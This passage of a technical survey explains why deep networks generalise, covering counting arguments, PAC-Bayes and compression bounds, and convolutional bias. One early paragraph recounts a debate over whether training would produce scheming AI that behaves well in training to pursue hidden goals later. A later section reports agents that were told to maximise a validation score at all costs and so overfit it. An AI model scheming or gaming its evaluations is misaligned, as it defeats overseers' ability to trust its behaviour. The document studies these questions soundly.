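The same study includes a learner that picks at random among all *functions* that fit the 64 training inputs. There are $2^{64}$ of them, and on any new input exactly half give the right answer, so this learner does no better than guessing. When Mingard and his co-authors excluded functions above a chosen complexity, the random learner's error grew in proportion to the limit. Raising the limit beyond the complexity of the target hardly affected the strongly biased network, because it rarely picks complicated functions even when it can represent them.

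A 2024 debate about AI safety also involved the difference between counting functions and counting parameter settings. Some researchers feared that trained AI systems would scheme, meaning that they would behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. One argument for this was that many more possible goals lead to scheming than to sincere good behaviour, so training would probably produce a schemer. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the same reasoning predicts severe overfitting, since nearly all functions that fit the training data fail on new data, yet networks generalise. Critics replied that we should count parameter settings, not functions. A counting argument then predicts generalisation, so the success of networks does not discredit such arguments. The reply seems right about overfitting, but the argument for scheming depends on how much of the parameter space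 schemers would fill, which we can't learn from a count of possible goals.

### Trained networks compared with random ones

The most direct test of the volume hypothesis is to draw random weights until a network fits the training data, as Chiang and co-workers did in *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2023). According to Buzaglo and colleagues, these networks generalised as well as networks trained by SGD, but the method is impossible with more than a few dozen examples. There are about a billion ways to sort 30 examples into two classes, so finding a network that produces a labelling of average probability takes about a billion draws. With 300 examples, it would take about $10^{90}$.

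For larger training sets, researchers have to calculate what random networks would do. The outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights follow a joint normal distribution on any set of inputs (a Gaussian process), and standard methods can restrict that distribution to networks that match the training labels. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues used this to compare random networks with trained ones in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images and stopping as soon as it made no training errors. They did this a million times from different starting weights and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images. Then they drew a million labellings of those images from the Gaussian process.

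The trained networks had an average test error of 1.88%, and the random ones 1.61%. There are about $10^{30}$ ways to label 100 images, but the same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the results in both samples. The two samples shared 913 labellings, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random draws. Training and random sampling typically produced these frequent labellings with probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. Only about one in $10^{25}$ of all possible labellings has three errors or fewer, so both methods mostly produced labellings from a tiny fraction of those possible.

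Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several other optimisers, though with more scatter where the calculation needed a further approximation. They conclude that most of the networks' bias towards good solutions exists before training, and that the optimiser adds smaller corrections.

However, the tasks were easy, with two classes and test sets of 50 to 100 items, and the random networks were infinitely wide. Mingard and his co-authors cite one study that instead sampled the weights of finite networks and found larger differences from SGD. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), limits the claim to wide networks and examines how the agreement breaks down when training changes a network's internal features. This restriction is substantial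 because learning useful features is a large part of what deep networks do on harder tasks.

### A counting argument

Buzaglo and his co-authors proved that random networks which fit the data usually generalise, if a small enough network can compute the true function. Suppose that the labels contain no noise, and that a random draw of the weights computes the true function with probability $q$. A function with an error rate above $\epsilon$ gives the right label on one random example with a probability below $1 - \epsilon$, so it fits all $n$ training examples with a probability of at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$. The true function always fits, so at least a fraction $q$ of all weight settings fit the data. On average over training sets, the share of bad networks among those that fit is therefore at most

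$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)^n}{q} \le \frac{e^{-\epsilon n}}{q}.$$

To bring this share below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1/q) + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

examples. The second logarithm is usually negligible, which leaves about $\log(1/q)/\epsilon$.

Buzaglo and colleagues reach nearly the same number with a different argument. Drawing random networks until one fits the data takes at most about $1/q$ attempts, because by then the true function has probably been drawn. The network that fits is therefore one of about $1/q$ functions chosen independently of the data, so the classical bound for a finite set of candidates applies, with $\log(1/q)$ as the logarithm of their number.

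The remaining task is to show that $q$ is not too small. Take a large network (the student) with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and no thresholds, whose weights can each take four values, including zero. Suppose that a network with only 40 hidden units (the teacher) computes the true function. The student computes it too if 40 of its units copy the teacher's and the other 960 have output weights of zero. The input weights of those 960 units can then be anything. This fixes $100 \times 40 = 4{,}000$ input weights and all 1,000 output weights, so

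$$q \ge 4^{-5{,}000}, \qquad \log(1/q) \le 5{,}000 \times \log 4 \approx 6{,}931.$$

About $6{,}931/0.05 \approx 139{,}000$ examples are enough for an error rate of at most 5%. A classical bound that counts all possible settings of the student's 101,000 weights would require 2.8 million examples. Doubling the student's width would double the classical figure but raise the 139,000 only to about 166,000.

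Deeper networks need more zeros, because each copied unit needs a zero weight on its connection from every spare unit in the layer below. The number of fixed weights is very roughly the geometric mean of the sizes of the teacher and the student. If each unit also has its own scaling factor, as in batch normalisation, setting that factor to zero can switch off a spare unit. The number of fixed values is then close to the size of the teacher, plus two for every unit of the student.

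Nobody knows how small a teacher for a real task can be. Buzaglo et al. calculated that their bound would account for ResNet18's test error of about 30% on ImageNet if a network with an eighth of ResNet18's channels per layer, and about 241,000 weights, computed the true labels. It seems doubtful that such a small network could do this when the full one gets 30% of the images wrong. They point out that ordinary training might not find such a teacher even if it exists. They also extend the proof to teachers that make some mistakes, but the number of examples needed then grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$.

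### Continuous weights and wrong labels

If weights can take any value in a range, the settings that copy a teacher exactly have no volume, just as a single point on a line has no length. Buzaglo and his co-authors dealt with this only for networks with one hidden layer. Madhow and Wang extended the argument to ReLU networks of any depth by measuring the volume of approximate copies.

Suppose a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ approximates the true function, and the student has width $W$ and depth $D$. In each of the student's layers, $w$ units carry the small network's computation and $W - w$ are spare. The weights between one layer and the next fall into three groups:

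- The $w^2$ weights between carrying units must be close to those of the small network.
- The $w(W-w)$ weights from carrying units to spare ones must be close to zero. With high enough thresholds, the spare units then always output zero.
- The $W(W-w)$ weights that lead out of spare units are free, because they multiply zeros.

Only $wW$ of the $W^2$ weights in a layer are restricted, or $wWD$ in the whole network. Small errors in the weights can grow from layer to layer, so a deeper small network has to be copied more precisely. This adds a factor of $d$ to the logarithm of the volume. The probability that a random network which fits the data is wrong on a new input, by more than a fixed tolerance, is then at most of order

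$$\frac{wdWD}{n},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. With $w = 10$, $d = 5$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the numerator is 500,000, whereas the student has about ten million weights.

Wrong labels create a difficulty, because a network that fits them can't agree with the true function on the training set. Madhow and Wang solve it by adding a second small network to the first, which produces a narrow bump at each wrongly labelled point and zero at every other training point. The combined network fits all the labels and is still fairly small, so the volume argument applies to it. If $m$ labels are wrong, the bound becomes

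$$\frac{W(wD + m)\,d}{n}.$$

In the example, 100 wrong labels would double it. The bumps are needed only to show that enough volume exists, and a randomly drawn network does not have to contain them.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures the same kind of volume by how fast it shrinks. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of the weights whose expected loss is within $t$ of the minimum. For small $t$, and up to logarithmic factors,

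$$V(t) \propto t^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient. If each of $p$ parameters has its own separate effect, $\lambda = p/2$. Redundant parameters make it smaller. For example, let a model with two weights between −1 and 1 have the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The loss is below 0.0001 in only 0.008% of the square of possible weights, and $\lambda = 1$. If the model's output is instead $w_1w_2x$ and the true function is zero, the loss is proportional to $(w_1w_2)^2$. When either weight is zero the other is free, so $(w_1w_2)^2$ is below 0.0001 in 5.6% of the square, and $\lambda = 1/2$.

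For Bayesian prediction, which averages over many settings of the weights, the expected excess loss on new data is about $\lambda/n$ after training on $n$ examples. A network with a million weights can therefore learn as quickly as a much smaller model if most of its weights are redundant near the solution. The formula applies to a fixed network as the number of examples grows without limit, so it may not hold when the weights outnumber the examples.

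### Where gradient descent and random search differ

In Liu and Das's experiments, SGD's starting point changed test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 25 percentage points. It would not matter if SGD picked evenly among all the weights that fit the data. Valle Pérez and his co-authors do not claim to explain the effect of training techniques, which they put at a few per cent of accuracy in most cases, but a difference this large is hard to treat as minor. The counting argument shows only that bad solutions are rare when a small teacher exists, so an optimiser can still reach one if it starts nearby and takes small steps. Standard training recipes largely remove the dependence on the starting point, so they may come closer to an even choice than plain SGD does.

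The benefit of width is also hard to explain by volume alone. Madhow and Wang cite experiments by Peleg and Hein (2024), who found that in some settings wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD but not when drawn at random. In those settings the improvement must come from the optimiser, even if volume explains why the narrower networks generalised.

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied random search in matrix factorisation, where a product of random matrices has to match the known entries of a table. They proved that random search predicts the missing entries less well as the matrices become wider, and better as the number of matrices increases. Gradient descent therefore provably does better than random search on wide factorisations.

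Width matters because each entry of $W_2W_1$ is a sum of $k$ random terms, where $k$ is the width. With $k = 1$ the table has rank 1, and a few entries determine the rest. As $k$ grows, the entries become nearly independent normal variables, so the known ones contain almost no information about the missing ones. Depth has the opposite effect. As more random matrices of fixed width are multiplied, their product gets closer to rank 1, which helps generalisation if the true table has low rank.

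These results mean that the answer depends on the shape of the network, and that random search can fail on a task where gradient descent succeeds. They are consistent with the counting argument, whose guarantee also weakens as the student gets wider.

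## Can theory guarantee that a trained network will generalise?

The volume arguments guarantee generalisation only if a small network can compute the true function, which nobody can check for a real task. A guarantee that we could calculate for a particular network after training it would be more useful. The random-label experiments ruled out guarantees that ignore the labels, such as those based on the VC dimension or Rademacher complexity. Many theorists responded by applying the classical method only to the networks that training reaches on real data, for example networks whose weights stay small.

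### Why a smaller set of networks may not help

The classical method, uniform convergence, requires that on a typical dataset, every function in some set has a training error close to its true error. If the trained network belongs to the set, its generalisation gap must be small. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that the method can fail even with the smallest usable set, which contains only the functions that training produces from typical datasets.

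Their simplest example is a linear classifier trained on $n$ examples. The first part of each input is $2yu$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The second part, $z$, is pure noise, made up of $D$ independent normal numbers with variance $32/D$. Training starts from zero and takes one step of size 1 for each example, which gives the weights

$$w_1 = 2nu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i z_i.$$

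On a new input, the first part contributes $4y$ to the output, which has the right sign. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{n/D}$, or about 1 if $D = 1{,}000n$, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training example, the output is much larger, about $36y$, because $w_2$ includes that example's own noise, which has a squared length of about 32.

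Suppose we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels. The new dataset $S'$ is exactly as probable as $S$. A classifier trained on $S'$ has the opposite $w_2$, so its output on the examples in $S$ is about $(4 - 32)y = -28y$. It gets all of them wrong, although it is almost always right on new data. Nearly every dataset has a partner like this, so any set that contains the classifiers trained on typical datasets will include some trained on such partners. Within that set, error on the dataset and true error can therefore differ by almost 100 percentage points, so no uniform bound on the difference can be much below 100%.

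Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the moved points, although it classified random new points well. Its boundary lay between the spheres almost everywhere but bent around each training point. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale, with tiny fluctuations that hardly affect test error but make uniform bounds fail.

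Bounds based on the size of the weights can also grow with the amount of training data, even as test error falls. In five-layer networks trained on MNIST one example at a time, test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, while two leading bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error by about 63% but multiplied the bounds by at least 4.8. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

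One objection to the linear example is that the partner's classifier has a much higher error on $S$ than its true error, whereas a guarantee only has to exclude classifiers whose error on $S$ is too low. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their argument would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but they see no easy way to get one from existing techniques, which control both directions. Their results also leave open whether uniform bounds work for networks trained with weight decay.

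### Paying for description length

An alternative is to give each function its own bound, which is tighter for functions we considered likely in advance. Before looking at the data, assign every function $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$, so that the weights add up to at most 1. For one fixed function, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its training error by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Allow $h$ a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$, set the two equal and solve for $t$. The failure probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every function satisfies

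$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

This is the countable-hypothesis bound. It holds for any training procedure and for infinitely many functions, as long as we can list them. It holds even if the prior is wrong, but a poor prior makes the bound loose.

A natural prior gives more weight to functions with shorter descriptions. If we use a code in which no description is the beginning of another, we can assign a weight of $2^{-K}$ to each function $h$ whose description takes $K$ bits. These weights add up to at most 1, and $\log(1/P(h))$ becomes $K\log 2$.

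Suppose that a network has been trained on 50,000 examples and compressed to 5,000 bits, and that the compressed version makes no training errors. With 95% confidence, its test error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{5{,}000 \times 0.693 + 3.0}{100{,}000}} \approx 18.6\%.$$

The number of parameters before compression does not appear. If the description took 10,000 bits instead, the bound would be 26.3%.

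If the labels are replaced with random ones from ten classes, a network that fits them all lets us reconstruct the labels from the pictures, so its description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the labels. Each random label takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, or about 166,000 bits for all 50,000. (Some random lists have shorter descriptions, but at most about one in 500 can be shortened by 10 bits or more.) The bound is then 107%, which guarantees nothing. Description length therefore separates real labels from random ones, as Zhang and colleagues' test requires.

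The PAC-Bayes bound extends this to a network whose weights we draw at random from a distribution $Q$ each time we use it. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) In one common form, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far $Q$ is from the prior $P$. If a weight can take 1,024 equally likely values, specifying one takes 10 bits. If any of 64 neighbouring values works equally well, and $Q$ chooses evenly among those, the divergence is 4 bits. This gives the old argument for flat minima a precise form.

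### From handwritten digits to language models

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to obtain the first bounds below 100% for modern networks with more parameters than training examples. They trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, then replaced each trained weight with a normal distribution and adjusted these distributions to minimise the bound. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, which do not depend on the data.

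For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was about 7,400 bits and the bound on test error was 16.1%. The actual test error was about 3.4% for the randomised network and 1.8% for the original. A network with five times as many parameters had a bound of 22.3%. When the labels were random, the divergence rose to about 290,000 bits and the bound became useless.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reported the first bounds for ImageNet, obtained by compressing networks with standard engineering tools, but called them "far from tight". *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* lists the resulting guarantee as an error of at most 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing.

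Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks much further. They let training move the weights only along a limited number of random directions:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pw.$$

A random seed is enough to regenerate the starting weights $\theta_0$ and the matrix of directions $P$, so the description needs only the short list $w$. They rounded its entries to a few values and gave the most common values the shortest codes. All the bounds below are on test error, in per cent, and hold with 95% confidence.

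| Dataset | Compressed size (KB) | Prior fixed in advance | Prior from training on another dataset | Prior from part of the same training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 | 58.2 | 35.1 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 44.4 |

(The sizes are for the prior fixed in advance.)

The 16.6% error bound for CIFAR-10 is valid, but it explains little about why the network generalises. To get it, Lotfi and colleagues trained an ordinary network on part of the data, counted only the bits needed to change it afterwards, and measured its error on the rest. The best bounds came from barely changing the network, so the guarantee amounts to testing a finished network on data it has not seen, which works for any model, however complicated. They argue that only bounds with a prior fixed in advance account for the whole of learning, and for CIFAR-10 that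 bound is 58.2%.

They also used the bounds to compare training methods. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the bound was 74.7% with SGD and 75.3% with full-batch training, so the noise in SGD made almost no difference to the guarantee. This agrees with Geiping's experiments on accuracy.

Guarantees are harder to prove for language models, partly because their loss has no upper limit and the words in a text are not independent examples. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss by counting a model's active internal features instead of its parameters. For GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.84 bits per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing and a measured loss of 6.43.

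Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained much tighter bounds for a narrower question. They further trained a finished language model with four billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Only the change to the model counts towards complexity in their bound. They first trained a "teacher" with many adjustable parameters, then trained a "student" to imitate it using very few parameters, each rounded to one of five values.

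In four subject areas, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above that of the model it started from. In three of the areas, the bound subtracted 7 to 8 points to account for the change made by further training. With roughly 450,000 examples, that corresponds to a description of the change about 1 KB long. The further training therefore taught the student something that carries over to new questions of the same kind. The bound does not cover the original training, where the model acquired most of its abilities.

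### Did generalisation need rethinking?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues from these bounds that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". The random-label experiments challenged a theory that penalises a model for everything it *could* represent. The countable-hypothesis and PAC-Bayes bounds, both decades old, depend instead on the function that training selects. Wilson recommends very flexible models with a "soft inductive bias", a preference for simple solutions that doesn't rule out complicated ones.

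Wilson's main example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error on the data} + \sum_{j} \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

For a single example with $x = 1$ and label 1, and with $\gamma = 10$, the exact fit with the smallest penalty has a constant term of about 0.9, a linear coefficient of 0.09 and a quadratic one of 0.009. The high-order terms contribute almost nothing, and grow only when needed to fit the data. Wilson's polynomial therefore fits simple data with a simple curve but can also pass through every point of pure noise. In Wilson's view, textbooks recommend polynomials of intermediate degree because they penalise all the coefficients equally.

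Wilson also reproduces part of the random-label experiment without a neural network. A Gaussian process fits CIFAR-10 perfectly, even with some labels altered, and its accuracy on new pictures falls steadily as more labels are altered. The marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the training labels before seeing them, also falls. It corresponds directly to a PAC-Bayes bound and is closely related to the probability that Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated for random networks.

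Wilson seems right that the experiments contradict no established theorem and that networks are not the only models that can fit noise. Description length also gives a precise sense in which an enormous network can be simple, which Zhang and colleagues said was missing. But this old framework, though compatible with good generalisation, does not yet explain it. Researchers still had to discover that trained networks compress well, and the bounds do not explain why they do. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks appear to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions.

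The evidence on model size is also mixed. Wilson reports that recent bounds become tighter for larger models, but Lotfi and colleagues say a limitation of their 2022 method is that it favours networks with fewer parameters, although larger ones tend to generalise better.

### What the bounds do not cover

Most of these guarantees apply to a different network from the one people would use. Dziugaite and Roy's bound covers a randomly perturbed network, Lotfi's covers a compressed one, and Zhu's covers a student network. The difference can be large. Lotfi's bound on CIFAR-10 is 58.2%, and about 26 points of that come from the network's 1.2 KB description. The remainder implies that the compressed network misclassified roughly a third of its training pictures, whereas ordinary networks fit all of them.

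Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example suggests that this difficulty may be fundamental. Setting the noisy weights $w_2$ to zero leaves a classifier with only a few weights and a good bound. The original classifier predicts almost equally well, but Nagarajan and Kolter proved that uniform convergence cannot extend the guarantee to it. They suspect that compression works on deep networks by removing a similar noisy part. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) cites Suzuki and co-workers (2020) and Than and Phan (2025) for attempts to bound the unmodified network.

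A compression bound also holds however we found the network, so it applies widely. It can explain why a simple, compressible network generalises, but not why training finds one. The volume argument offers a possible reason, since simple functions take up much more of the weight space than complicated ones.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), Jiang and co-workers compared many measures for predicting which of several networks will generalise best, and found none that was reliable in every setting. Gastpar and co-workers proved in 2024 that, for overparameterised models, no bound calculated only from the training set and the trained network can be tight for every learning algorithm and every source of data. A description-length bound, for example, gives a complicated network a poor guarantee even if the true function is equally complicated and the network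 has learned it exactly. A useful bound therefore has to rely on assumptions about which functions are likely in practice.

### Why research agents do not overfit their benchmarks

Description length may also explain why machine learning researchers overfit benchmarks less than expected. They try many designs on the same benchmark and keep whatever scores best, which should lead them to overfit its test set even if they never train on it. When Recht and co-workers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2019, models were less accurate on them, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over.

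In an Amazon study, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether this is because successful strategies have short descriptions. They used AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude because an agent, unlike a human researcher, can start again with no memory of earlier work. One agent, the explorer, repeatedly changed a model, trained it and saw its score on a validation set. Another agent summarised the explorer's strategy in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent, the reproducer, received only this summary and the training data.

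Across eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Without a summary, it only matched the explorer's first attempt. For one language model, a 16-token summary was enough to convey about 30 design choices, but performance dropped sharply with 8 tokens. Such short summaries work because the reproducer can already apply the standard methods, so the summary only has to specify which ones to use.

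In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model beat the previous best, and it did at least as well on all eight tasks. This allows a direct guarantee. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the first attempt always counts as an improvement, so there are

$$\binom{49}{6} \approx 14 \text{ million}$$

possible records of when the seven improvements occurred. That is about 24 bits of information from the validation set. With 5,000 validation examples, the seventh model's validation accuracy is then within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence for all seven models together. On the five classification tasks, the measured differences between validation and fresh data were at most 1.9 points.

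Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the explanation fail by giving explorers direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer at every one of these 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64, because the summaries did not preserve advantages that came from individual validation examples.

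The guarantee from yes-or-no feedback covers the explorer's own models, but the one from short summaries covers only the reproducer's, and it is loose. With 100,000 possible tokens and 5,000 validation examples, a 32-token summary allows an error of about 20 points. Both guarantees fail if the language model behind the agents saw the validation data during its own training. Bertran and colleagues think such exposure is unlikely to explain their results, because the explorers improved gradually and very short summaries did worse, but they could not rule it out.

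In *Why don't machine learning research agents overfit?*, Roth (2026) extends the explanation from research agents to communities of human researchers. For both groups, the explanation concerns the choice of a training method. The method can have a short description even if the network it produces memorises every training example.

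## How much depends on the data and the architecture?

A preference for simple functions helps only if the functions we want to learn are simple. For every possible labelling in which an image outside the training set is a cat, there is another in which it is a dog and all other labels are the same. Any prediction for that image is right under exactly one of the two. Averaged over all possible labellings with two classes, every learner is therefore right on 50% of unseen examples. Wolpert and Schaffer proved this in the 1990s, and the result became known as a no-free-lunch theorem. A learner that beats chance on simple labellings must do worse than chance on some complicated ones.

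### Real labels are compressible

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the theorem matters little in practice, because real problems look nothing like labellings drawn at random from all those possible. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string. Nobody can compute it in general, but any way of compressing the string gives an upper limit.

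A trained classifier can compress labels. If it gives the correct label a probability of $q$, an efficient code needs about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits for that label. With a network that always gives the right label a probability of 0.5, each label takes 1 bit, so CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels shrink from about 166,000 bits to 50,000 bits plus the description of the network. Goldblum and his co-authors greatly compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried.

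They also proved that this cannot work for random labels. If the $n$ labels are random draws from $C$ classes, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every classifier $h$ has an average log loss on them of at least

$$\ln C - \frac{\ln 2}{n}\Big(K(h) + 2\log_2 K(h) + \log\frac{1}{\delta} + c\Big),$$

where $K(h)$ is the classifier's own complexity and $c$ is a small constant. Uniform guessing has a loss of $\ln C$, so apart from the small terms, a classifier cannot save more bits on the labels than its own description takes up.

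Networks seem biased towards simplicity even before training, as Valle Pérez and colleagues found for classifiers. Goldblum's group found the same bias in language models. With random weights, GPT-2 generates repetitive sequences such as 0101010101 far more often than irregular ones. The group also tested convolutional networks on data with no spatial structure by turning rows of tables, on subjects such as flight delays and advertising clicks, into small pictures with one pixel per column. The networks predicted new rows well, and compression bounds accounted for most of their accuracy.

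The evidence on labels is somewhat circular. The compressor is itself a neural network, so the results show only that the labels are simple *for networks*. People also chose these benchmarks partly because machines could learn them. But generalisation requires only that the data and the network match, whatever the reason.

### The dimension of pictures

Pictures are also much simpler than their pixel counts suggest. An ImageNet picture at the usual size consists of $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ numbers, but nearly all settings of those numbers look like static. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe it. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between similar pictures. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows like $r^d$,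 so when $d$ is large, a point's nearest neighbours are all almost equally far away. If $T_j$ is the distance from a picture to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate $\hat d$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\hat d} = \text{average over pictures of}\;\; \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}.$$

With $k = 2$, the estimate is about 20 dimensions if the second neighbour is always 5% further away than the first, and 1.4 if it is always twice as far away.

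Depending on $k$, the estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. To check the method, Pope and his co-authors applied it to artificial pictures from an image generator with 128 inputs, some of which they could hold fixed. With ten inputs free, the estimate was near ten. With all 128 free, it never exceeded 32 and was no higher than with 64 free, so the method may underestimate the dimension of varied datasets. Three other methods gave widely different estimates for CIFAR-10 (7, 11 and 96), but all are far below the 3,072 numbers in each picture.

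Intrinsic dimension also affects how much data a network needs. Pope's group trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart in generated pictures. The more of the generator's inputs they let vary, the more examples the networks needed to reach a given test error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels across made almost no difference. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 in more dimensions also increased the number of examples needed.

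But low dimension can't be the whole explanation. Sampling just the corners of a 26-dimensional cube takes 67 million points, and ImageNet has only 1.3 million pictures, so the labels must also vary in a simple way from picture to picture. Replacing the labels with random ones doesn't change the pictures or their intrinsic dimension, so intrinsic dimension alone fails the test that Zhang and colleagues set.

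### Locality and weight sharing

The data cannot explain why two networks trained on the same pictures generalise differently. On CIFAR-10, Inception and a fully connected network fitted the training set equally well, but their test accuracy differed by 33 points. Regularisation added only three to five points for Zhang and colleagues' convolutional networks.

A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with constraints on its weights. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, illustrate this with a picture of two rows and three columns and a filter of two by two. If we number the pixels $x_1$ to $x_6$ row by row, the layer's two outputs are

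$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_4 + w_4x_5 \quad\text{and}\quad w_1x_2 + w_2x_3 + w_3x_5 + w_4x_6.$$

The layer is local, because each output depends only on a small patch of the picture. It also shares weights, because both outputs use the same four. A fully connected layer would have twelve independent weights here instead of four. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a three-by-three filter has 27 weights and produces 1,024 outputs if we pad the edges. A fully connected layer with as many outputs has 3.1 million weights.

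A convolutional filter that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere, whereas a fully connected network has to learn each position separately. Rearranging the pixels of every picture in the same way would make no difference to the fully connected network, but the convolutional network would lose most of its advantage.

### A proved gap in the number of examples

A wide enough fully connected network can represent anything a convolutional one can, since training could set the unnecessary weights to zero and make the rest match the convolutional network's shared weights. But Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that on some tasks, a fully connected network trained by standard methods needs far more examples than a convolutional one.

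The proof uses rotational symmetry. A first-layer unit with weights $w$ depends on its input $x$ only through $\langle w, x\rangle$, which stays the same if we rotate $w$ and $x$ together. Each step of SGD adds multiples of the training inputs to $w$, so rotating the data rotates the steps too, and normally distributed starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. So if we apply the same rotation to all training and test inputs, a fully connected network makes the same predictions, apart from the effect of its random starting weights. If it can learn a task from a given number of examples, it must also be able to learn every rotated version of that task from the same number.

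Suppose each input has $d$ numbers, all zero except for one that is $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the sign of that number. Adding up the numbers gives the label. But if the non-zero number is in a position that did not occur in training, the new input is perpendicular to every training input, and a fully connected network does no better than chance. With fewer than $d/2$ examples this happens at least half the time, so the error rate is at least 25%. A network that applies one shared weight at every position can learn the rule from a single example.

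In one classification task, the inputs are $2d$ independent normal variables, and the label records whether the first $d$ or the last $d$ have the larger sum of squares. A fully connected network of any depth and width needs on the order of $d^2$ examples to get its error below a certain constant, while the number a two-layer convolutional network needs does not depend on $d$. The fully connected network needs more examples as $d$ grows because the rotated versions of the rule form a family with $d^2$ free parameters, and each label supplies at most one bit of information about them. The convolutional network treats all the numbers within each half alike, so it only has to learn how to weigh one half against the other.

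Adam rescales each weight separately, which breaks the rotation symmetry, but reordering the pixels still makes no difference to a fully connected network trained with it. Li and his co-authors therefore used a texture task, in which the network must tell whether the two white pixels in a row of $d$ pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. A fully connected network needs at least $d/10$ examples to reach an average error of 25%. A convolutional network that fits its training data needs nine examples to have a 99% chance of getting every case right, however long the row is.

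Li and colleagues chose these tasks to suit convolution, so the theorems do not establish how much of the 33-point gap on CIFAR-10 has this cause. They do show that the optimiser alone can't explain generalisation, because in the main result no choice of learning rate, momentum or weight decay removes the fully connected network's disadvantage.

### Replacing architecture with data

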